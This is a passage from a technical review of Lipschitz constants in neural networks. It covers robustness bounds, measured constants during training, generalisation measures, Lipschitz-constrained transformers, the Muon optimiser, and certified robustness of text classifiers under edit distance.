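Rescaling a classifier's scores changes their Lipschitz constant but not how hard the classifier is to fool. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the constant with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently.

They consider a finite set of two-class classifiers and write $p$ for the logarithm of its size, which plays the part of the number of parameters. They assume isoperimetry, $p\ge n$ and a mild condition on the shape of the decision regions. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the best error that any member of the set achieves on new data, then its class stability is at most of the order

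$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}.$$

So with $p\approx n$, the typical input is within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the boundary. For inputs of length about 1 in 784 dimensions, that is about 0.04. A classifier that fits the noise and keeps the typical input a constant distance from the boundary needs $p$ of order $nd$, as in the original law. Without the condition on the decision regions, von Berg and colleagues prove only the weaker limit $p/(n\sqrt d)$. The theorem covers classifiers whose output jumps, such as networks with step functions or heavily rounded weights, to which a Lipschitz constant doesn't apply.

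Extending this to networks with continuous parameters is harder because two nearly identical parameter values can give opposite classifiers. The scores $0.001\tanh x$ and $-0.001\tanh x$ are almost the same function, but they classify every input except 0 differently. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average of $|g(x)|/\mathrm{Lip}(g)$, where $g$ is the score. This is the average certified radius from the margin certificate, so it never exceeds the average distance to the boundary, and rescaling $g$ doesn't change it. They prove the same $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ limit for it, up to logarithmic factors.

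The experiments tested the theory on fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with widths from 128 to 2,048, and on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with widths up to 1,024. They included only networks that reached 99% training accuracy. The distance to the boundary was estimated by making larger and larger adversarial changes to each image until the prediction switched, and the Lipschitz constant was estimated with ECLipsE. In the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both measures rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. Norms of the weights didn't follow test accuracy in the same way. The distance also rose with width in the convolutional networks, and in MNIST networks that used step functions.

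This agrees with the theory but tests it only loosely. Widening the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network from 256 to 2,048 units raises its parameter count from about 1.2 million to 36 million, while $nd$ is 154 million. The theoretical upper bound on the distance rises about fivefold over that range, but the distance itself need not rise, and the experiments don't check how close the networks come to the bound. Attacks can also overestimate the distance. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so their behaviour may not apply to accurate classifiers.

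## Measurements of trained networks

Most networks are trained without a Lipschitz constraint, and several studies have measured how training affects them. Their Lipschitz constants grow many times over during training. Very wide networks end up smoother than networks that are only just large enough to fit their data. But the product of spectral norms, which appears in bounds on the generalisation gap, tends to be larger in networks that do better on new data.

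### How far apart the bounds lie

Nobody can compute the Lipschitz constant of a large network exactly, but two easy calculations give upper and lower bounds. The product bound is an upper bound. The length of the gradient at any input is at most the constant, so the largest gradient length in a sample of inputs is a lower bound. The two-layer example from the start of this report has a true constant of 3 and a product bound of 6. The largest gradient length in a sample is 3 if the sample contains a point with positive $x_1$, and 2 or 0 otherwise.

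Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant for networks without regularisation. They did not use tighter upper bounds, such as those from semidefinite programming, because these take too long to compute on all but the smallest image datasets.

In the first experiment, which was small enough to check with a dense search, a network separated three overlapping clusters of points in the plane. The largest gradient at a training point, which gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, was 135.8, and the product bound was 389.1. The search, over a million points, found a gradient of 144.2, only 6% above the lower bound. The lower bound was this close because the output changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and the training points lie close to those boundaries.

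For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The product bound was around $10^{27}$ before training began. A moderate error per layer is enough to produce the gap, since overestimating each layer's contribution by a factor of 6.3 across 50 layers makes the product too large by a factor of about $10^{40}$.

To test whether the lower bound was far too low, Khromov and Singh measured the gradient of a smaller network, ResNet-18, at a million mixtures of the 1,000 images where its gradient was largest. The gradients at the mixtures were less than twice as large as those at the images. Adversarially altered CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly. These results are good evidence about the constant near the data, but not in the rest of the input space, where Finlay and colleagues warned that it may be much larger. A lower bound also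 can't be used in the margin certificate.

### Growth during training

Khromov and Singh tracked the lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant while training fully connected networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional version of MNIST. With 256 units per layer, the lower bound grew 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units per layer, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Both bounds eventually levelled off.

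The usual classification loss favors ever larger scores, which would by itself explain why the Lipschitz constant grows during training, but the constant also grew in networks trained with squared error. An untrained network has the smallest constant but can't classify anything, so part of the growth comes from learning.

Luo models the growth of the product bound with stochastic differential equations, which describe quantities that drift and also receive random pushes. Gradient descent fits this description because each step uses a random batch of examples, so its gradient is the average gradient plus noise. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ has spectral norm $\sigma$, with singular vectors $u$ and $v$. A small change $\Delta W$ changes the norm by about

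$$\Delta\sigma\approx u^{\top}\Delta W\,v.$$

The average gradient therefore raises or lowers $\sigma$ depending on how it lines up with $uv^{\top}$. Noise in the same direction moves $\sigma$ up and down at random. Noise also has a second-order effect, which on average can only raise $\sigma$ because the spectral norm is convex. For example, the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 3. Changing the upper right entry to either 0.3 or −0.3 raises the norm to 3.017, so the two changes don't cancel. Luo combines the layers by taking the logarithm of the product bound, which turns it into a sum.

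Near the end of training, the average gradient is almost zero but the noise can remain, so Luo derives that the product bound grows without limit near convergence. But the bounds that Khromov and Singh measured levelled off. The two results may be compatible, since the noise also dies away in a network that fits every training example closely. Luo also uses the model to predict the effects of batch size, initial weights and wrong labels. For example, averaging over a larger batch reduces the noise, so the bound should vary less from run to run.

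The model's numerical validation uses CIFAR-10, and the convolutional network in that chapter has only five weight layers. The model describes the product bound, not the Lipschitz constant itself. In a deep network the two can differ so much that a correct prediction of the bound need not give any information about the constant. In their 2026 review, Luo and colleagues still describe how Lipschitz continuity evolves during training as an open problem.

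The learning rate also affects a network's smoothness. In *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained two unregularised digit classifiers that differed only in their learning rate. Their test accuracy was the same, but their smoothness differed throughout training. The same Lipschitz limit would therefore restrict one more than the other, which makes it hard to compare constraints at a single learning rate, as several of the experiments on image classifiers did.

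### Slow and fast variation

A network's Lipschitz constant depends on how quickly its function must vary to fit the data. The Fourier representation writes this function as a sum of waves. A wave $a\cos(kx)$ has a greatest slope of $ak$, so the Lipschitz constant of the sum is at most the sum of the products $ak$. Luo uses this representation to derive a bound of this kind.

Gouk and colleagues' toy function, $\sin x+\frac15\cos 19x$, illustrates the consequence. The slow wave contributes 1 to the bound on the Lipschitz constant. The ripple is only a fifth as high, but it contributes $19/5=3.8$. The total of 4.8 is within 0.1% of the true constant. A limit of 2 leaves room for the slow wave but forces a network to flatten most of the ripple, which explains what Gouk and colleagues saw. The risk is that a Lipschitz limit removes fast variation whether it is noise or useful detail.

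In Luo's experiments, low-frequency signals led to small gradient norms and high-frequency signals to large ones. The frequencies in the training data also affected how flat the loss was around the trained weights.

### Width and wrong labels

As a network gets wider, its test loss often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the network can only just fit its training data. Rosca and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that the loss peaks there because the network has enough capacity to fit the data but not enough to fit it smoothly, and that it falls again because larger networks can fit it smoothly.

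Khromov and Singh's measurements agree with this guess. They trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The largest gradient, the average gradient and the product bound all rose up to the threshold and fell beyond it, as did the test loss. They found similar curves for fully connected networks, for other image datasets and for squared error.

The fall beyond the threshold also fits the law of robustness, although the law doesn't imply that training will find a smooth fit. Khromov and Singh partly explain the link with test loss by proving that the variation in a network's predictions between random starting points is at most a constant plus a term that grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant. This is only an upper limit, so a large Lipschitz constant need not cause a large test loss.

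These measurements suggest that wide networks already get much of the benefit of a Lipschitz constraint without one, which could explain why explicit constraints have had little practical impact outside a few areas. This may be true for accuracy on new data, but it can't be true for robustness, since ordinary wide networks are still easy to fool.

Khromov and Singh expected a network's Lipschitz constant to rise with the share of wrong labels while the network can still fit them, and then to fall. To see why, suppose the correct label is 1 for positive $x$ and −1 for negative $x$, and someone replaces every label with a coin toss. If a network can memorise the tosses, its output must jump up and down between neighbouring points, which makes the constant large. A network too small to memorise them does best by outputting 0 everywhere, which has a Lipschitz constant of 0.

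In convolutional networks of many widths trained on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the labels shuffled, the Lipschitz constant rose and then fell as the share of shuffled labels increased. It peaked at a higher share in larger networks. Heavily overparameterised networks also fitted random labels more smoothly than smaller ones did. A small constant can therefore mean either that a network has fitted its data smoothly or that it has failed to fit them, and only the training error distinguishes the two cases.

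### Complexity measures compared

The spectral margin bound suggests that networks with a small product of spectral norms should have a small generalisation gap. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested how well this product and more than forty other complexity measures predict the gap. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Repeats and a set of networks trained on images of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained each network until its loss reached 0.01, so that differences in training fit could not explain differences in the gap.

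The study scores a measure by taking the share of network pairs that the measure and the generalization gap rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A perfect measure scores 1, one unrelated to the gap scores about 0, and one that always gets the order wrong scores −1. The study also averages the score over comparisons in which only one setting changed, to guard against measures that score well only by tracking a setting such as depth.

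| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed, average | Only depth changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 |
| Product of spectral norms, divided by the margin | −0.57 | −0.46 | −0.91 |
| Spectral margin bound | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |

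The path norm adds up the products of squared weights along every path through the network. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to raise the training error to 10%.

A score of −0.56 means that in about 78% of pairs, the network with the larger product had the smaller gap. Depth accounts for much of this, because deeper networks had smaller gaps in this study and a product over more layers is usually larger. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that uses a sum over the layers. This changed the score for depth from −0.91 to 0.91, but the scores for the other six settings stayed the same, all negative. More dropout, for example, made the gap smaller and the norms larger.

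An upper bound can be true and still rank networks in the wrong order, so these results don't contradict the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. But they weaken the evidence that the bound depends on the right quantities. That evidence came largely from comparing a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the dataset artificially, so conclusions drawn from them may not carry over to ordinary training.

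The norm of the gradient with respect to the input, which measures the function near the data, did better than the product over the layers. On the house-number dataset, the gradient norm scored 0.64 over all pairs, while the product scored −0.56. But the 0.64 came almost entirely from changes in depth and dropout. When only the learning rate changed, the gradient norm scored −0.23.

Von Berg and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues' study as evidence that the distance to the decision boundary correlates consistently with generalisation, but the study doesn't support this. Jiang and colleagues measured the gap between a network's output scores, not a distance between inputs. The correlation of this margin with generalisation was only 0.12 over all pairs of networks, and −0.59 when only dropout changed.

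### Worst cases instead of averages

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that an average can hide total failures. They argued that a measure that explains generalisation should predict the effect of every change in the settings under study. They compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, where the networks in each pair differed in one setting. Every measure predicted the wrong direction every time for at least one change of setting.

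Spectral measures did poorly on average here too. Unlike most of Jiang and colleagues' networks, these did not use dropout, so dropout alone can't explain the poor result. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would narrow the generalization gap, but some measures based on other norms of the weights grew with more data in small, shallow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had already found that the spectral bounds also grow with more data.

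The effect of width was the hardest to predict. Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons between widths showed a difference in the gap that exceeded the random variation between runs. This may help explain an apparent conflict between the other two studies. Khromov and Singh found that the product bound falls with width beyond the interpolation threshold, while Jiang and colleagues' wider networks tended to have larger products and smaller gaps. However, the correlation for width was weak, at −0.22. The networks were also trained differently. Jiang and colleagues varied dropout and weight decay and used batch normalisation, whereas Khromov and Singh used no regularisation.

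A strong correlation would not show that a smaller constant causes a smaller gap. Jiang and colleagues point out that a setting such as depth may change both the measure and the gap without either affecting the other. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from linear classifiers. Training a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that give each training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The length of the weight vector reflects how far apart the classes lie in the data, and it gives a bound on the error that may even match the true error. But doubling the weights after training changes no prediction, so the length can't determine the error.

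The natural remedy is an experiment that changes the measure directly, for example by penalising it. Jiang and colleagues note that even this can mislead, because the penalty may make training harder and gradient descent may already favour the same solutions without it. More recently, *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

### How far apart the classes are

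Robust networks are usually less accurate on unaltered images, and some researchers concluded that this trade-off was inevitable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether images of different classes are too close together for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the infinity-norm distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table compares the smallest of these distances with the usual attack size. Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

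| Dataset | Usual attack | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The measurements leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets. Robust classification is impossible only if the classes are within twice the attack size of each other, and in all four datasets they are further apart than that.

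Yang and colleagues then prove that a robust classifier exists whenever classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f_i(x)=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\text{class } i),$$

and choose the class with the smallest value. Moving $x$ by some distance changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each $f_i$ is $1/r$-Lipschitz. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other $f_j$ is at least 2. A change of size $r$ raises $f_y$ to at most 1 and lowers $f_j$ to no less than 1, so no smaller change can alter the answer. With a separation of 0.212, as in CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack.

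The theorem assumes that one knows every image that could belong to each class, but a training set contains only a few of them. Even when the classes are separated, images of the same class need not be close together, so a new picture of a dog may be further from every dog in the training set than from some of the cats. The theorem therefore shows that an accurate and robust classifier can exist for these images, but not that anyone can learn one from 50,000 examples. In Prach and Lampert's construction, for example, a robust classifier exists but no method can learn it from the available data.

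The scale of the data also determines which Lipschitz constants are reasonable. If a function must score 1 on one class and −1 on another, and the classes are $2r$ apart, its Lipschitz constant must be at least $1/r$. Rosca and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking half-moons of points. It fitted the points badly with a Lipschitz limit of 1, but much better when they raised the limit to 10 or kept it at 1 and rescaled the data.

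The effect of a Lipschitz constraint also depends on where it applies. On the same half-moons dataset, Rosca and colleagues searched small neighbourhoods for the steepest slope in each. A gradient penalty smoothed the function mainly around the training data, allowed the layers to have large norms, and did not reduce accuracy. Spectral normalisation smoothed the function everywhere and reduced accuracy.

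### Smoother networks with wider gaps

Yang and colleagues also measured how smooth trained classifiers are near test images. For each image, they searched within the attack limit for the change that gave the largest ratio of output change to input change, and they averaged these ratios across images. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under attack measured using a ten-step attack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a setting $\beta$ that controls how strongly it smooths the network.

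| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Local constant | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 6.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 14.8 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$, with dropout | 84.7 | 52.3 | 8.1 | 11.9 |

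Ordinary training gave the network with by far the largest local Lipschitz constant, and the attack fooled it on every image. The gradient penalty and TRADES with $\beta=1$ gave almost the same local constant, but the TRADES network resisted the attack on twice as many images. Robustness also depends on the margin, so the local constant alone can't determine it.

The smoother networks had generalisation gaps 1.9 to 2.6 times as large as the ordinary network's. This conflicts with Yoshida and Miyato's experiments, in which their penalty made networks less sensitive and narrowed the gap. On Restricted ImageNet, the gradient penalty narrowed the gap from 4.3 points to 2.6, but adversarial training widened it to 5.9.

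The experiments trained networks on different tasks. Yoshida and Miyato restrained the weights while the network learned the ordinary task. Adversarial training is a harder task that needs more data, and on CIFAR-10 it left a 50-point gap between training and test accuracy under attack. Dropout has no direct connection with Lipschitz constants, but it narrowed this gap for every robust method and also made the TRADES networks smoother. With plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout narrowed the gap even though the local Lipschitz constant rose from 26.2 to 31.6, so a smaller gap doesn't require a smoother network.

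## Lipschitz constraints in transformers

Most current language models are transformers. The product bound fails for standard transformers because their attention layers have an infinite Lipschitz constant. Transformers that replace these layers with ones whose constants are finite can train without some of the usual stabilising techniques, but the accurate ones have Lipschitz bounds far too large to guarantee robustness.

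### Why attention has no finite constant

A transformer for text splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The token's new vector is a weighted average of all the tokens' values. To compute the weights, the layer scores each token by the dot product of its key with the query of the token being updated. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Small fully connected networks alternate with the attention layers, and each of these blocks has a residual connection.

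Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that the output of such a layer can change arbitrarily fast. In the simplest case each token is a single number $x_i$, and the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ is $a\,x_ix_j$. If $x_i=0$, all of its scores are 0, so its output is the plain average of the $N$ inputs. A small change in $x_i$ tilts the weights towards the tokens on one side, and the output moves with slope

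$$a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N)+\frac1N.$$

Suppose $a=1$ and the tokens are $-s$, $0$ and $s$. The slope at the middle token is $(2s^2+1)/3$, which is 1 for $s=1$, 67 for $s=10$ and 6,667 for $s=100$. With $s=10$, moving the middle token from 0 to 0.3 moves its output from 0 to about 9.5. The slope grows without bound as $s$ increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for every $s$. Kim and colleagues warn that training may become unstable when some inputs are near zero and others are large.

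If the inputs stay within a fixed range, attention's Lipschitz constant is finite but depends on the range. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ tokens from a bounded set, the constant grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Ordinary transformers keep the inputs in a range with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. But layer normalisation also has an infinite constant. It turns $(0.001,-0.001)$ into $(1,-1)$ and $(-0.001,0.001)$ into $(-1,1)$, which multiplies the distance between the two vectors by 1,000, and closer pairs of this form give larger factors.

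### Replacing the parts

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. A distant token then gets almost no weight, so it can't change the average much. In the example, with scores $-(x_i-x_j)^2$, the slope at the middle token never exceeds about 1.65 for any $s$. The layer is Lipschitz if queries and keys use the same matrix, a constraint that ordinary layers don't have. The proved bound for the 2-norm still grows slightly faster than $\sqrt N$. Brau and colleagues also describe a simpler fix by Dasoulas and others, who rescale the attention scores during training.

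Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, replaced four parts of an image transformer:

- Their attention scales queries, keys and values to a length of about 1, so a large input can't produce a large score.
- Their normalisation subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Each residual block multiplies its output by a small factor $\alpha$ before adding its input back.
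- They divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm once, before training.

The small factor keeps the bound from growing exponentially with depth. If each of $M$ blocks computes a function with constant at most $\kappa$, ordinary residual connections give a bound of $(1+\kappa)^M$. With $\alpha=1/M$ the bound is $(1+\kappa/M)^M$, which is below $e^{\kappa}$. For $\kappa=1$ and 12 blocks, that is 2.6 instead of 4,096. But $\kappa$ is large for attention. With 49 tokens and every other quantity in Qi and colleagues' formula set to 1, $\kappa$ is 4,898, which raises the limit to $e^{4,898}$. The bound also holds only at the start of training, because nothing keeps the weights at their initial norms afterwards.

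Qi and colleagues trained their models on ImageNet without warmup, which usually means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it. Training diverged when they put standard attention back, and did not converge with standard layer normalisation. Ordinary transformers train successfully with both parts, so these results show that the parts fail in this design without warmup. The spectral scaling of the initial weights made no difference to accuracy, since a common initialisation without that guarantee also reached 81.6%. The smallest full model scored 83.5%, against 82.7% for the transformer it was based on, but it also had added convolutions. Removing these lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in shorter runs, so they could account for the whole gain.

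### Sensitivity to inputs and sensitivity to weights

Qi and colleagues expect a stable network to have two properties. Its output should change little when its input changes slightly, and also when its weights change slightly. The first property concerns robustness, and the second matters for training because each training step changes the weights.

A network with two weights and output $w_2w_1x$ has sensitivity $w_2w_1$ to $x$ and $w_2x$ to $w_1$. If both weights are 1 and $x$ is 1,000, the network is 1-Lipschitz in its input, but a training step that changes $w_1$ by 0.01 changes the output by 10. Both sensitivities contain the factor $w_2$, so limiting the weights helps limit both. Steady training also requires moderate values throughout the network, while a robustness certificate requires a small Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

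### Training under an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept the weights limited throughout training. They changed each of the $N$ residual connections to

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. They also divided the attention scores by the vector dimension $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt d$. With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz as long as its inputs have an average size of at most 1 per entry.

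After every training step, they brought the norm of each weight matrix back under a limit $\sigma_{\max}$. This norm is the spectral norm rescaled for the matrix's shape, and it equals the ordinary spectral norm for square matrices. One method, spectral normalisation, scales down all singular values by the same factor. Another, the spectral soft cap, mainly lowers the large ones. It applies $x-\alpha x^3$ and then $x+\alpha x^3$ to every singular value, using only matrix multiplications. With $\alpha=0.1$, a singular value of 1 drops to 0.973, while one of 0.1 barely changes.

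The first model had 2 million parameters and was trained on Shakespeare's text. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, it predicted 60% of the next tokens correctly and had a lower loss than a standard baseline, though the baseline may not have been well tuned. In the harder test, a model with 145 million parameters was trained on text from the internet and compared with a heavily tuned baseline. Accuracy in the table is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

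| Model | Limit $\sigma_{\max}$ | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned baseline | none | infinite | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | none | $10^{130}$ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 14 |
| Spectral soft cap | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 160 |

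Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$. The bound is this large because the constants multiply from layer to layer. A fully connected block contains two weight matrices, so a limit of 16 on each allows the block a constant of more than 200. The true constant may be far smaller. The activations (the numbers passed between layers) never exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, far below the worst case the bound allows.

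The constrained models trained without three common stabilising devices: layer normalisation, separate normalisation of queries and keys, and a function that squashes very large output scores. The same architecture without weight limits diverged. This is good evidence that limiting the weights can replace those devices at this scale. It doesn't show that a small Lipschitz constant stabilised training, since a bound of $10^{264}$ excludes no function of practical interest. Newhouse and colleagues did not know whether training would stay stable in larger models, and they had to find the weight limit and two other scaling constants by trial and error.

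### Muon

Newhouse and colleagues trained these models with Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and others released in 2024. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, with singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. It sets all the singular values to 1 and takes a step of size $\eta$ along $-UV^{\top}$. If the average has singular values 3 and 0.01, the step is the same size in both singular directions. In practice, Muon approximates this with a few matrix multiplications, because computing the decomposition exactly would be slow.

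Muon spread quickly, and by 2025 Moonshot AI had used a variant, MuonClip, to train a trillion-parameter model. MuonClip also limits the query and key weights directly to stop attention scores from growing too large.

People used Muon at large scale before anyone had fully analyzed it, but some theory already existed. In 2024 Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, two of Muon's creators, interpreted its step as steepest descent under a spectral-norm limit. Among all changes to a matrix with spectral norm at most $\eta$, $-\eta UV^{\top}$ lowers the loss fastest. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses the same reasoning, but limits the change to each pixel instead of the singular values of the change. The steepest-descent interpretation leaves out the running average and weight decay that people usually combine with Muon.

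Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ turns the limit on each step into a limit on the weights. The update is

$$W\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)W-\eta\,UV^{\top},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(W_{\text{new}})\le(1-\eta\lambda)\,\sigma(W)+\eta.$$

If $\sigma(W)$ is at most $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is also at most $1/\lambda$, so $\sigma(W)$ stays within this bound. If $\sigma(W)$ starts above $1/\lambda$, the excess is multiplied by at most $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. Adam gives no comparable guarantee, because its steps have no fixed spectral norm.

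Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that Muon with weight decay in effect minimises the loss subject to $\sigma(W)\le1/\lambda$. Under their assumptions, training converges to a point where no small step within this limit lowers the loss to first order. In a ResNet-18 with $\lambda=2$, singular values that began above the limit of 0.5 fell below it within about 400 steps and stayed there. The limit also held in larger image models and in language models of 100 and 300 million parameters.

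The proof assumes a smooth loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and a learning rate and gradient noise that both shrink towards zero. It describes which problem Muon solves but doesn't explain why Muon trains quickly. The limit can also be loose. A weight decay of 0.1 allows each matrix a norm of 10, so the product bound for twelve matrices in a row can reach $10^{12}$.

Networks trained with Muon seem to lose less performance under tighter Lipschitz bounds. Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 image classifiers and 800 small transformers with various weight constraints, and Muon consistently gave both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. They suggest the strict limit on the weights is the reason, but did not test this separately.

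### Certificates counted in edits

Measuring the robustness of a text model requires a different distance, because a letter can't change by a small fraction. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For example, "cat" is two edits from "card".

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) computed Lipschitz constants with respect to Levenshtein distance for small convolutional classifiers that read text character by character. An insertion changes the sequence of character vectors by at most the length of the longest vector, and a replacement changes it by at most the largest distance between two vectors. Each convolution can then multiply the change by at most the sum of its kernel's norms over all positions, because one changed character appears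 in several windows. Dividing each layer by its constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. The certified radius is the margin divided by the network's Lipschitz constant, rounded down, so a margin of 2.7 with a constant of 1 certifies two edits.

The table gives percentages of test texts. For each dataset, the results are from the version of the method that certified the most texts at one edit.

| Dataset | Clean | Certified, 1 edit | Under attack, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Under attack, 2 edits |
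|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8 | 38.8 | 62.2 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6 | 31.4 | 67.4 | 5.9 | 59.8 |
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| Fake news | 98.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

On the news topics, trying every possible single edit showed that 62.1% of the texts were correctly classified and robust. The certificate proved robustness for somewhat less than two thirds of those texts, but took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. The fake-news figures are based on only 50 articles. The constraint also reduced accuracy a lot. On the short reviews, the same design classified 86% to 89% of held-out texts correctly without the constraint and 63% to 67% with it, while always giving the more common answer scores about 56%.

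Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to doing this for transformers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers do poorly when they read single characters. The tokenisers they use instead can turn one changed letter into several changed tokens, so a certificate would also need a Lipschitz constant for the tokeniser.

Randomised smoothing avoids these obstacles because it works with any classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each element of a sequence at random with probability $p$, classifies many such copies and takes a vote. Edits can change the classification only of copies in which an edited element survives. If a class wins a share $\mu$ of the votes, its share after $r$ edits is therefore at least $\mu-1+p^r$. With $p=0.9$ and $\mu=0.95$, the class keeps its majority through five edits. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives an edit-distance certificate from the top two classes'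 shares. As with images, the guarantees hold only with high probability.

Brau and colleagues know of no transformers that are Lipschitz by design and certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models. They consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to steady training than to certification. The language model with a bound of 10 shows why certification is difficult. Replacing one token can move its vector by up to 2 in the norm that Newhouse and colleagues use, so the bound allows the output to move by up to 20. The model's outputs have a size of at most about 8 in that norm, so they can never be more than about 16 apart. The bound alone therefore guarantees nothing when an attacker's replacement moves the token's vector by the full 2.
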